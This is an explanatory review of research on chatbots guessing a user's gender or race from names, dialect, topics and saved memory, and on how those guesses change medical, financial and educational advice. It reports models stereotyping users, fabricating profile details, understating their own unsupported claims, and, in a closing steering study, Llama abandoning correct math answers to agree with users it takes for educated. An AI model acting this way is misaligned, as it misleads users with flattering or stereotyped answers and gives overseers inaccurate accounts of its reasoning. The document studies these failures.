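# How chatbots' guesses about a user's gender or race change medical, financial and educational answers

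## What demographic inference by a chatbot is

Demographic inference is a chatbot's guess about a user's gender, race or other demographic group when the user has not stated it. Suppose two people ask a chatbot whether chest pain that began this morning warrants a trip to the emergency room. Their messages are identical except that one ends with the name Emily and the other with Lakisha. The chatbot may send both to the hospital, or it may send one and suggest that the other rest and call a doctor next week. The same could happen with a question about what salary to ask for or a request for help with algebra. Experiments disagree about how often this happens and with which models.

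A milder case appears in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The researchers took a request for 5 "ECE" projects from a public collection of chats and sent it to ChatGPT under different user names. ECE can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering, and the mix of education and engineering projects ChatGPT suggested changed with the name. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", the mix no longer differed between names.

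Such a case has four steps. A cue appears in the text, here a first name. The model guesses something about the person from the cue. The guess changes the answer. The changed answer then does harm if it leaves the person worse off or repeats a demeaning idea about their group. The process can stop at any step. A model may register that Lakisha is more often a Black woman's name and still answer exactly as it would have answered Emily, and an answer can change without hurting anybody. So an experiment in which a model correctly guesses users' race does not establish whether its advice changes, and a change in advice may have some cause other than a guess about race.

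### How a name gets into the answer

A language model, the program inside a chatbot, writes by prediction. It takes all the text in front of it, calculates a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. If *x* is the text in front of the model and *y*₁, *y*₂, *y*₃ are the successive pieces of the answer, then

P(answer | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × P(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

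The term *x* includes the latest question, the company's instructions to the model, the earlier turns of the conversation, any profile the user has filled in, and any saved memory, meaning facts about the user that the chatbot has stored and adds to later conversations. If someone pastes in a résumé and asks about chest pain twenty messages later, the name at the top of the résumé is still part of *x*.

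The model learned its probabilities from human writing, in which names, dialects, hobbies and jobs appear with some words more often than others. Those associations helped it predict text during training, and they can still affect its answers to requests for help where they are irrelevant. Eloundou and colleagues give a small example from an unfinished version of GPT-4o-mini, before the stage of training that rewards preferred answers. When asked "What is 44:4", it gave "Melissa" an answer about adults and infants, and "Anthony" one about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished model told both that 44 divided by 4 equals 11. One pair of answers proves little, since a chatbot's replies vary by chance, but it illustrates how an irrelevant association could change an answer.

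Chatbots get users' names in several ways. In 2024 ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of a user's chats, and the name was the most common memory it stored. Pi, a chatbot from Inflection, asked every user for a first name. How a chatbot gets the name seems to matter little. Eloundou and colleagues supplied names through saved memory and through a user-written profile, and the harmful gender biases they measured with the two methods correlated at 0.97.

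Chatbots now store much more than names. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes memories that ChatGPT creates from health conversations to personalize later chats. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) describes "financial memories", such as a plan to buy a car early next year. People also don't keep sensitive questions in a separate place. When OpenAI gave early testers a dedicated health area, more than 70% of their health-related conversations took place outside it, because the questions came up during other tasks, such as planning meals.

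### Cues, guesses and the option of not guessing

A demographic cue is anything in a conversation that may suggest the user's demographic group, such as a first name, a dialect, a topic or a saved fact about the user. An explicit label states the group directly, as in "I am a Black woman". Cues vary widely in strength, and some questions contain none.

*DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions that give a human reader no grounds for guessing who wrote them, such as what a person should know before going on a cruise. In the paper's example, a model told to guess describes the writer of the cruise question as a woman, white, well off, urban and highly educated. Its reason for "woman" is an assumed preference for planning leisure travel in advance. The right response was abstention, which means refusing to guess when the evidence does not support a guess. Each model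 is scored by its response rate, the share of questions on which it names a group, and the ideal score is zero. Because the models were told to guess, the score measures how readily they follow that instruction without evidence. A model with a high score may or may not make the same guesses unprompted in an ordinary conversation.

A chatbot can guess a user's group without putting the guess into words. A model turns text into long lists of numbers, its internal activations, and researchers usually look for the user's group there with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations to detect what they encode. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, gave three openly available models short introductions, some with a stated group ("Hello I am a 16-year-old…") and some without. After each introduction they added the unfinished sentence "I think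 the age of this user is", or the same with gender, race or social class, and recorded the activations at that point. They trained the probe to tell the groups apart, with "no information" as one of the options, then applied it to conversations in which a simulated user talked only about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits. If the probe outputs "female" after a chat about clothing design, the activations resemble those that follow a woman's introduction. "Guess" here means only that resemblance and does not imply belief or intent.

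In one conversation the researchers published, a user says he is a man, but after discussing clothing design and similar topics with him, Google's Gemma 2 9B infers that he is a woman. So a model can keep guessing a user's identity even after the user has stated it. The researchers tried to correct this by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations to change what it represents or says. They took the direction from the probe and used it to push the model back toward the user's stated identity.

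### When a changed answer is a stereotyped one

Implicit personalization is when a chatbot changes its answer to fit its guess about who the user is, without being asked to and without saying so. Panda and colleagues call this "silent personalization". Neplenbroek and colleagues use "implicit personalization" more loosely, to cover both the guess and its effects.

A lot of personalization relies on facts the user has supplied, not on demographic inference. In its announcement of the finance feature, OpenAI shows two ChatGPT answers to the same request for a savings plan. Without access to the user's accounts, ChatGPT offers general tips on takeout, subscriptions and automatic transfers. With access, it refers to a $110,000 salary and a few months of spending, and proposes saving an extra $500 to $750 a month. Two users with different accounts would get different plans, and both would want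 that, because they supplied the facts and know that the chatbot is using them. It would be implicit personalization if a chatbot without such facts proposed a lower savings target to a user named Lakisha than to one named Emily.

It would also be a stereotyped answer, meaning one that differs because of a generalization about a group that is false or irrelevant to this user's question. Even a true generalization can be irrelevant. Average incomes differ between groups in the United States, but a group's average is weak evidence of how much money Lakisha has in the bank, and the chatbot could have asked her.

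### Whose group is it?

Studies of bias in chatbots cover three situations that are easily confused. In the first, a user states their own group, as in "I'm a Black woman and my chest hurts," and the issue is whether the model uses that fact well. In the second, the user says only that their chest hurts and signs the message "Lakisha," so anything the model does with race rests on a guess. In the third, a doctor writes that a 52-year-old Black woman has arrived with chest pain and asks which tests to order. The message gives the patient's race but not the doctor's. Similarly, a chatbot may get a question about a loan from a loan officer describing an applicant or from the person who wants the loan.

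Eloundou and colleagues call fairness toward the person typing "first-person fairness" and fairness toward the people described "third-person fairness". Most earlier research on fair algorithms dealt with third-person fairness because it developed around loan approval, criminal sentencing and résumé screening. Eloundou and colleagues argue for shifting attention to first-person fairness because people may use chatbots more to write their own résumé than to screen other people's. Both kinds can matter in one conversation, as when a user named Lakisha asks for help with a reference letter for Emily.

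Findings from one situation do not necessarily apply to another. The doctor's message presents race as part of the case and partly invites the model to use it, which a signature does not. A model could rank loan applicants even-handedly and still give borrowers with different names different advice about what to apply for, or the reverse. Many of the larger and better-known experiments in medicine and lending concern people described to the model, so for any striking number it helps to check whether it concerns the user or someone the user described.

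### Swapping the name

The standard way to test for an effect is a counterfactual audit, in which researchers send a model the same request with only the demographic cue changed and compare the answers. The method predates chatbots. In a study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious applications for thousands of jobs, some under names like Emily or Greg and others under names like Lakisha or Jamal. Applications with white-sounding names received callbacks at a 50% higher rate, as Eloundou and colleagues recount. Because the experimenters chose the names, differences in the applicants' qualifications could not explain the gap.

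Chatbots suit the method well because a researcher can send the same message a thousand times under a thousand names, which an employer would not tolerate. Longer conversations are harder to test. If the first reply changes with the name, a real user would have written something different next, so replaying the original user's later messages under a new name would not reproduce a realistic conversation. Eloundou and colleagues therefore used only the first message.

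Chance is a bigger problem. Suppose ChatGPT answers the ECE request with education projects half the time and engineering projects the other half, whatever the name. If we pair one answer given to a woman with one given to a man, the woman gets education and the man engineering in a quarter of pairs (0.5 × 0.5), which looks like a stereotype even though the name had no effect. In another quarter, the pattern is reversed. Eloundou and colleagues subtract the rate of reversed pairs from the rate of stereotyped pairs, which here gives zero. Now suppose, with invented numbers, that women get education projects 70% of the time and men 40%. The stereotyped rate is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, the reversed rate is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, and the difference is 0.30, the same as the gap between 70% and 40%.

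Another safeguard is the re-run baseline, which is how often a model changes its answer when a researcher sends the same prompt again unchanged. If advice to see a doctor changes in 8% of repeats and 9% of name swaps, the name accounts for very little of the change. Even a clear difference between the two rates doesn't establish construct validity, which means that a test measures what it is said to measure. "Lakisha" may suggest an age or a social class as well as a race, so replacing it with "Emily" can change all three at once.

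### Kinds of harm

A changed answer can do three kinds of harm. It can take an opportunity away from a person, which researchers call allocational harm, as when a chatbot suggests a lower opening figure in a salary negotiation or nudges a student away from engineering. It can give a person worse help, such as an algebra explanation that skips a step or medical information with an error in it. It can also portray a group as less capable or fit only for certain roles, which is called representational harm and can happen even if the user loses nothing. One answer can do more than one kind of harm. Suggesting education projects to a woman and engineering projects to a man reinforces an old idea about who belongs where, and the education projects are useless to her if she is an engineering student.

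Eloundou and colleagues scored quality and stereotypes separately, which let them detect harmful gender stereotypes that a check of accuracy alone would have missed. They found no statistically significant difference between genders in qualities such as accuracy and clarity, and the stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of the pairs of answers to a random sample of English prompts.

Some differences are harmless, such as greeting a user by name or filling in the name on a form. The same paper lays out a disagreement over whether chatbots should adapt their answers in other ways. Names are an unreliable guide to gender or race, which is a reason to ignore them, but an answer that fits the likely user might serve more people better on average.

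### How many people ask such questions

An effect too small to notice in one conversation can add up over many. About half of US adults used AI chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026).

Health is a common use of chatbots. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health reason, 25% to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. A changed answer about chest pain would matter most for that last group. OpenAI says more than 300 million people bring health questions to ChatGPT each week.

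Estimates of how many people use AI for money questions are lower and depend on what the survey asked. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports a Gallup study in which three-quarters of Americans had sought financial guidance in the past year and 18% of those had used AI for it, or roughly one adult in seven. Verasight's *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments* (2026) asked about any use for finances or investing and found 25%. Only 9% of adults had let a chatbot's answer influence how they saved, budgeted or spent. OpenAI reports that more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about money.

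Students are the heaviest users. Stephenson and Armstrong (2026) found in *New HEPI and Kortext Report* that 94% of UK undergraduates use generative AI to support assessed work. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) report in *How Teens Use and View AI* that 54% of US teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots for help with schoolwork by autumn 2025, and 43% had used them for math problems. OpenAI's *Learning never stops* (2026) reports that US messages about classwork and homework peak at more than 460 million a week during the school year.

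Use also differs by race. The adult figures below come from Kikuchi and colleagues and the teenage figures from McClain and colleagues, whose sample had too few Asian teenagers to report separately. The figure for Asian adults covers English speakers only.

| Group | Adults who use chatbots for health | Teens who have used them for schoolwork | Teens who do all or most schoolwork with them |
|---|---|---|---|
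| White | 29% | 49% | 6% |
| Black | 35% | 60% | 18% |
| Hispanic | 39% | 62% | 16% |
| Asian | 56% | n/a | n/a |

The widest gap is in the last column. Black and Hispanic teenagers are two to three times as likely as white teenagers to do most of their schoolwork with a chatbot. If tutoring answers do get worse when a model infers that a student is Black or Hispanic, the students who rely most on chatbots would be the ones getting worse answers.

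## How a chatbot guesses the gender or race of the person asking

Names, dialects, writing styles, topics, earlier conversations and saved memories can hint at a user's gender or race. Researchers can try to find out what a model infers from these cues by asking it directly or by examining its internal activations, and the two methods often give different results.

### Names

First names are convenient cues for experiments but less reliable as evidence about a person. Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *ImplicitBBQ* that Jean is a woman's name in English and a man's in French, and that Sameer suggests a Hindu in some communities and a Muslim in others.

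The gender a name suggests can be partly detected in a model's activations. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, and added an instruction to sign off with a common man's or woman's name. A linear probe on the activations of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, could tell the women's names from the men's with at best 72% accuracy, against 50% by chance. The names had virtually no effect on the finished letters and emails, but GPT-4 wrote those, so the experiment doesn't show that the same model encoded the gender of the names and then wrote without using it.

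Race seems harder for a model to guess from a name. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Tonneau and colleagues asked the larger Llama 3.1 8B to name a user's race from a first name, a dialect or an earlier conversation. The model mostly answered "White" unless the user had stated their race.

### Dialect and writing style

A dialect is a variety of a language with its own grammar and vocabulary, such as African American English. Van Koevering and Field review earlier studies that found stereotypes and errors in models' answers to prompts written in African American English or Nigerian English. Together with Tonneau's result, this suggests that dialect can change a model's answer even if the model, when asked, would get the writer's race wrong. The model may be responding directly to the wording, without first guessing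 the writer's race.

Writing style is a subtler cue than dialect. Linguists have found that women, on average, use more hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives ("lovely") and words such as "we" and "our". Van Koevering and Field had GPT-4 rewrite 427 real requests in two versions, one full of these features and one direct and impersonal. A probe on Llama 3.2 3B told the two versions apart with 98.8% accuracy.

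That is far higher than the 72% for names, but the two figures measure different things. The probe learned to separate hedged wording from direct wording, which a reader could do by looking for "maybe" and "isn't it". It learned nothing about the writers' gender, so its accuracy doesn't show whether Llama connects hedging with women. The rewritten requests also contained unusually many hedges and tag questions. Van Koevering and Field found hedges in about 5% of the text they checked from a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and tag questions in less than 1%.

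Both the wording and the gender of the name were easiest to detect in the fifth of the model's 28 layers (the successive stages of calculation that process the text). The paper's abstract presents this as a hint of a shared mechanism, but the paper's analysis found little interaction between the two, and one layer can hold many unrelated kinds of information.

*LLMs Infer Protected Attributes Beyond Proxy Features*, a 2024 workshop abstract by Staufer, reports an early, less controlled result. Changes in tone, spelling errors and local references affected the qualifications models attributed to a user and the jobs they recommended. Staufer did not tie these signals to particular groups, which seems wise, since poor spelling may come from haste, dyslexia or a phone keyboard.

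### Topics and earlier conversations

People in different groups talk to chatbots about somewhat different things. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues examined PRISM, a public collection of 8,011 conversations between language models and 1,500 people in 75 countries who had reported their gender, ethnicity and other details. Women discussed recipes, travel and holiday planning more than men did, while men were more likely to discuss AI, sports, music and television. Black participants talked more about religion and spirituality than others. A topic is therefore usually only weak evidence about a user, since many men also ask for recipes.

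Everyday characteristics are an especially poor guide to a user's race. Vedula and colleagues collected 140 candidate cues, such as having a beard or celebrating the Fourth of July, and asked people which group each one brought to mind. The researchers kept the 60 cues on which people substantially agreed. None of these was a cue for race, so they dropped race from the benchmark. If people can't agree on which ordinary traits signal race, a model has little basis for guessing race from them.

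Indirect cues can still get past a model's training against stereotypes. In an example from the same paper, Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer when asked about someone described as Muslim or named Mohammed, but gave a stereotyped answer about a person who "prays five times a day". The person in the example was not the user, so a user who mentioned their own prayers might get a different result.

To test how much a model can infer from the many cues in a whole conversation, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues gave PRISM conversations to Kimi K2.6, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and asked it to pick the user's gender, ethnicity and five other characteristics from lists. It got gender right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for always guessing the most common gender in the data. Its score on ethnicity was 68%, below the 73% it would have got by always guessing the most common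 ethnicity. Kimi guessed "male", "18–34 years old" and "native speaker" too often.

These conversations are more realistic than most test material but still differ from ordinary use. PRISM's participants were paid, and in about three-fifths of the conversations they were asked to discuss their values or something controversial. Each test also used only one conversation, while someone who has asked the same chatbot for help every day for a year has probably revealed much more.

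### Saved memory

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,050 saved memories from 80 ChatGPT users who had requested their own data under European privacy law and donated it. ChatGPT had saved 96% of the memories without an explicit request. Under OpenAI's stated policy, ChatGPT should not save sensitive facts such as race, religion or health unless the user asks. The researchers estimated that 7% of the memories contained data in the law's specially protected categories, most often about health. The estimate is approximate because GPT-4o sorted the memories, and it agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time.

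A memory can suggest a user's group without naming it, as a note about a pregnancy would suggest the user's gender. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports health disclosures in 41% of 7,051 ChatGPT memories. Most of these, about a quarter of all the memories, fell into a category the paper calls "socio-demographic health proxies".

### What models guess from neutral questions

Panda and colleagues' audit, DAIQ, removes the cues altogether. It used 212 questions from six fields, including healthcare, finance and education. Typical questions were how to improve a credit score and how to apply for university scholarships. The researchers gave them to 18 models and asked about five attributes of the person asking, each with two options: male or female, White or Black, low or high income, urban or rural, and low or high education.

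The response rate for an attribute *A* is

RR(*A*) = *R*(*A*) / *Q*

where *Q* is the number of questions and *R*(*A*) is the number on which the model names a group. Answers such as "unknown" count as abstention. For GPT-4.1 mini, Panda and colleagues list 157 questions that the model attributed to a man and 53 that it attributed to a woman. Its response rate for gender is therefore (157 + 53) / 212, or 99%. Splitting the rate by group gives 74% for men and 25% for women.

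GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed each of the five attributes nearly 100% of the time, while GPT-5 almost always abstained. Larger models did not consistently abstain more than smaller ones. A model could also guess some attributes much more often than others. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, seldom guessed race or gender but guessed an education level for more than 95% of the questions.

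When models guessed, they usually guessed that the person was male, White, urban, well off and highly educated. "Black" was rare in every model family, and "rural" hardly appeared. Guesses about gender were the least uniform, and Gemini 2.5 Pro attributed more questions to women (82) than to men (57). These defaults persisted when the researchers changed the setting that controls how random the answers are, so they were not due to chance in the models' sampling.

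The models also had to give reasons for their guesses. For the question about what to know before a cruise, the example answer gives "White" because White people supposedly take more cruises, and "urban" because city dwellers live closer to cruise terminals. It treats the request for information as a sign of high education, though that reasoning would apply to anyone who asks a chatbot for information.

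Across models, guesses of "female" tended to come with reasons about caregiving, empathy, teaching, nursing or planning a trip. Technical vocabulary and an analytical tone led to guesses of "male". The models usually gave a specific social or occupational reason for guessing "female", but often justified "male" only by calling it a neutral assumption. Some models wrote that their reasoning was speculative or biased and then named a group anyway. These reasons are evidence of which associations the models can produce, but they may not explain the guesses, because language models often describe their own reasoning inaccurately.

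The main objection to DAIQ is that its prompt instructs models to "decide on the best options" without offering "unknown" as one, so they are being told to guess. A model that follows the instructions gets the worst possible score, and only a model that departs from the requested format can get a perfect one. GPT-5's result is impressive given this setup, but the other models may have guessed nearly 100% of the time largely because they were following instructions. Panda and colleagues' own follow-up supports this reading. When they offered "unknown" and told the models to avoid stereotypes, guesses about gender and race almost disappeared.

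Forcing the models to choose also makes their default guesses harder to interpret. A model that must pick White or Black for an unknown American will be right more often if it picks "White", because there are more White Americans, and the same goes for "urban". Population figures don't explain the preference for "male" as easily. DAIQ compared three models' answers and found a small lean toward the guessed gender, but it did not otherwise examine what happens when nobody asks for a guess.

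### Reading the guess from inside

Linear probes require access to a model's activations. Outside researchers have that access only for open models, so the results below don't cover ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

To train a probe, researchers first collect texts whose authors' groups they know. They run each text through the model and record its activations at a chosen layer and position as a list of numbers, *h*. The probe has its own list of weights, *w*, for each group. It multiplies each number in *h* by the corresponding weight and adds up the results, along with a constant *b*, to get a score for the group. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

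P(group *c* | *h*) = exp(*w*_c · *h* + *b*_c) / Σ_k exp(*w*_k · *h* + *b*_k)

Suppose *h* contained only two numbers, 3 and 1, and both constants were zero. With weights of 1 and −1 for "female", the score is 3 − 1 = 2. With weights of −1 and 1 for "male", it is −2. The probability of "female" is then e² / (e² + e⁻²), or about 98%. Training adjusts the probe's weights until the probabilities fit the known labels, and the researchers then test the probe on texts it has not seen. The language model does not change during training or testing. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) uses this formula for race and ethnicity, and treats each group's list of weights as that group's "direction" inside the model.

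#### The first user probes

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) brought this method to chatbot users. The researchers studied Llama-2-Chat-13B, which is now several generations old. They had no suitable collection of labeled human conversations, so they used GPT-3.5 and the Llama model to generate conversations with users of a given age, gender, education or social class. Their probes identified those attributes from Llama's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy, which the researchers took as evidence that the model builds an internal representation of its user.

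A reanalysis from October 2026 weakens that conclusion. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a simple classifier on the same conversations, using only counts of words and short strings of letters and no language model. It did about as well as the probes. In the table, "most common group" is the accuracy of always guessing the largest group.

| Attribute | Most common group | Word and letter counts | Chen and colleagues' probe |
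|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 94% |
| Education | 33% | 97% | 96% |
| Social class | 33% | 96% | 97% |

GPT-3.5 and Llama had written the attribute into the conversations so plainly that counting words was enough to detect it. When Garg trained the word counter on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's, its accuracy for gender fell to 76%, which suggests that it had partly learned how GPT-3.5 portrays women and men rather than anything about the users. Garg adds that this does not prove the model has no internal picture of the user, because the test was too easy to show whether it has one.

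#### A more controlled test

A 2025 study by Neplenbroek and colleagues separated what users say about themselves from what they talk about. The researchers built 14,000 conversations from templates and ran them through Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Each conversation began with an introduction, in which the user either did or did not state their demographic group, followed by six rounds of requests. The requests mentioned items that were either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypically linked to a group, such as miso soup for Asian users and beer for men.

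The researchers trained the probes only on the opening introductions. The probes reached 100% accuracy there, which means little because "I am a woman" is easy to recognize. Applying them to the later rounds was a more informative test. A word counter trained on the introductions could not infer race from "miso soup", so a probe that outputs "Asian" there must be relying on associations within the language model.

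Gemma's probe returned "Asian" in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian content and 7.4% of neutral ones. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. Stereotypes about women, men, teenagers and Hispanic people also had significant effects in both models. In neutral conversations, OLMo's probes returned "no information", and Llama's mostly did too. This is somewhat reassuring after DAIQ, because it suggests that these two models don't infer a race or gender when the conversation gives no evidence of one.

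Gemma's readings should be treated with more caution because, in neutral conversations, they became increasingly random as the conversation went on. For both Gemma and Llama, the age probe also drifted toward "child" for no obvious reason. The researchers therefore also measured surprisal, defined as −log P(word). A lower surprisal for "Asian" after "I think the race of this user is" means the model assigns that word a higher probability. Surprisal also showed that stereotyped topics affected all three models.

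Guesses were more accurate when users stated their identity, but they could still be wrong. After six neutral rounds, Llama's probes still matched the user's stated group more than 90% of the time, while OLMo's accuracy for age fell to 67%. When the topics clashed with the stated identity, Llama's probes identified the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Gemma's results were worse for users who had said they were non-binary or white, and for users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests. The probe favored the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of these conversations and the stated group in only 24% to 39%.

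Asking a chatbot what it has inferred about a user is a poor way to find out. When simulated users who had not stated their group asked questions such as "What is my race?", the models named the group suggested by stereotypes in the conversation at most 2% of the time. Indirect requests sometimes revealed the inference. After a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, Llama responded to a request for a story about a festival "from my culture" with one that featured Korean street food and K-pop.

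#### Whether the model uses the information

A successful probe shows that someone can recover a piece of information from the activations, but not that the model uses it in an answer. A model might link miso soup with Asia because it has learned about food, and that link could be present in the activations without affecting the answer to a user's question about a tax form.

Before recording the model's activations, Neplenbroek and colleagues insert an unfinished sentence, adopted from Chen and colleagues, that prompts the model to infer the user's race. This is a milder version of DAIQ's instruction to guess, and it may produce an inference that the model would not otherwise have made. Chen and colleagues also trained probes at the end of the user's own message, without the added sentence, and these were only slightly less accurate. But Garg's objection applies to these probes too, because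 they used the same conversations.

To test whether a chatbot's information about a user affects its answers, Chen and colleagues changed that information by steering, which meant adding a multiple of a probe's weights to the activations in ten of the model's layers. They steered once toward "female" and once toward "male", then had GPT-4 judge which of the two answers suited which user. GPT-4 matched the answers correctly on 28 of 30 questions, which were chosen because gender might affect the answer. Steering other attributes sometimes had harmful effects. When the researchers steered toward low social class, the chatbot said there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had offered them before.

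Pushing hard on these directions can change a chatbot's answers, but this doesn't show that they affect ordinary answers. A strong push toward "female" may work much like adding "I am a woman" to the prompt, while the faint trace left by mentioning a hobby may do nothing. Van Koevering and Field's causal test has a related weakness. They replaced the activations from a hedged request with those from its direct version, one layer at a time, and found that replacements in the early layers changed the model's predictions most. But each replacement carries over every difference between the two requests, so the test can't isolate a guess about gender.

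Chen and colleagues also tried their probes on real people. Nineteen participants chatted with the model while a dashboard displayed its apparent guesses about them. After six turns, the dashboard was right an average of 78% of the time across age, gender and education. Averaged over all turns, it was right more often for men (70%) than for women (59%), but with only eight men and eleven women, that gap could easily be chance. One man who asked for help choosing an outfit kept getting suggestions for dresses. The dashboard showed that the model had guessed he was a woman, which would explain the suggestions.

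Probes have been less accurate on larger collections of human conversations. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues trained them on Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, using PRISM and a second collection of 26,521 conversations from India and the United States. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both missed and false identifications. The best probes scored about 40 when choosing among all the groups in the data, and about 70 when choosing between two equally common groups, where random guessing would score 50. English proficiency was the easiest attribute to identify. These results suggest that the near-perfect scores in earlier work depended heavily on invented users who talk in stereotypes. A model may still easily identify the group of a real user who fits a stereotype.

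### Profiles that models invent

A guess that a chatbot saves does more damage than a passing one. Dash and colleagues judged 84% of the donated ChatGPT memories to be directly grounded in what users had said. That is a fairly good record, but the remaining 16% would still leave many users with at least one unsupported memory.

Models do much worse when they write about a user they barely know. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) created 150 fictional users and gave 12 models three facts about each, typically a job and a hobby or two. The models had to write a dating profile, plan a weekend trip, draft a recommendation letter, choose a birthday gift, describe the user's apartment and identify the user's main source of stress. Their responses contained 143,616 separate claims about the users.

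Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the claims into four types. A grounded claim repeats something the user said, and a reasonable one goes a single common-sense step beyond it. A stereotyped claim relies on a generalization about the user's demographic group or occupation. A fabricated claim has no basis at all. A human annotator who labeled 400 of the claims without seeing the model's labels chose the same type 90% of the time. The researchers combine the last two types into an over-inference rate:

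over-inference rate = (stereotyped claims + fabricated claims) / all claims

On average, 10.5% of claims were stereotyped and 31.1% were fabricated, or 41.6% in total. This combined rate ranged from 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for Qwen3-8B. Only about a quarter of the claims repeated something the user had said.

These numbers depend heavily on the tasks. The rate was 58% when models had to describe a stranger's apartment from three facts, which nobody can do without making things up. With a real user, a chatbot might have asked about the apartment, but the test didn't include one. The rate was 27% for the birthday gift, where a model could draw on a stated hobby. When the researchers instead asked the models to list what they could infer and link each inference to its evidence, the same judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences incorrect.

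Most of the invented details also had nothing to do with gender or race. The stereotyped details come closest to demographic inference, but they include assumptions about occupations, such as that a software engineer's apartment "probably has a modern, functional design". More relevantly, fictional users who fit a familiar pattern, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga, had an over-inference rate of 44.8%, compared with 37.0% for those who defied one, such as a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting. The gap appeared in all 12 models, which suggests that a recognizable type makes a model more likely to assume other details about the person.

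Models' reports about their own guesswork were a poor way to compare them. Qwen3-8B classified 13% of its own claims as unsupported, while the judge classified 49% of them that way. Across the 12 models, those that reported less over-inference tended to show more of it (a correlation of −0.60). With so few models, this estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from −0.90 to just above zero. Self-review was more useful for comparing responses from the same model. For most models, it identified the responses with the most unsupported claims fairly well.

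Sun and colleagues also tested how guesses build up in memory over eight rounds of conversation, using only two fictional users. GPT-5.5's stored profile grew from an average of about 19 inferred attributes to 125, while GPT-5.4 nano's barely grew. The five models that added attributes fastest removed only 0.4% to 5% of them between rounds. In one case, GPT-5.5 recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" and kept it after the user described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun". The researchers had instructed the models to preserve attributes they had already recorded, which partly explains the accumulation. A commercial memory system with different instructions might discard far more.

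## When the guess changes the answer

Wording that hints at a user's gender or race can change a chatbot's answer either by leading the model to guess who the user is or by affecting the answer directly. Suppose a user writes, "Maybe it's nothing, but my chest has felt kind of tight since this morning." The model may associate hedging with women and give the advice it tends to give women. Or it may treat "maybe it's nothing" as a sign that the pain is mild and suggest waiting a day. In that case the answer doesn't depend on a guess about gender, and a man who wrote the same sentence would get the same advice. Women would still get less urgent advice on average if they hedge more often than men.

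Preventing a model from guessing a user's gender would not fully fix the problem, because the model would still respond to phrases like "maybe it's nothing".

### Telling the routes apart

If we treat the guess as a single value *g*, such as "woman" or "man", the probability of a given answer is

P(answer | cue) = Σ_g P(*g* | cue) × P(answer | cue, *g*)

This is a simplification, since a model's activations don't hold a single, clear guess, but it shows two ways a cue can affect the answer. On the guess route, the cue changes P(*g* | cue), the probability that the model takes the user for a woman. On the direct route, the cue changes P(answer | cue, *g*), the probability of the answer for a fixed guess.

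In an invented example, a model guesses that the user is a woman for 80% of hedged messages and 30% of plain ones. Regardless of wording, it recommends the emergency room to 60% of the users it takes for women and 70% of those it takes for men. It therefore recommends the emergency room to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 62% of users who hedge and 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 67% of users who write plainly. A model that made no guesses about gender and only reacted to hedges like "maybe it's nothing" could produce the same percentages, so we can't distinguish the two models by comparing their answers.

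To tell whether a model's answer depends on its guess about the user or on the user's wording, researchers have to change one and hold the other fixed. They can use steering to change the guess while the words stay the same. If the answer changes, guesses of that kind can affect that model's answers. They can also change the words and use steering to hold the guess in place, so any remaining gap comes from the words. Wrong guesses also provide evidence. If a model takes a Black user for a white one, the user should get the advice white users get if the guess determines the advice, or the same advice as anyone else who writes that way if the wording does.

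### Changing the guess but not the words

*Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated* describes a steering test on Llama-2-Chat-13B, the old model for which Chen and colleagues built their user probes. The test used 1,000 grade-school math problems. In each chat history, the model had answered correctly and the user had replied, without giving a reason, that they were quite sure of a different, wrong answer. The experimenter steered the model toward treating the user as educated or uneducated and counted how often it accepted the user's answer. As a control, the experimenter also steered the model by the same amount in a random direction. In a follow-up pilot, the model's first answer was wrong and the user's correction was right.

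| Steering | Model gives up a correct answer | Model accepts a valid correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 86% |
| Toward "educated" | 97% | 99.5% |
| Toward "uneducated" | 39% | 64% |
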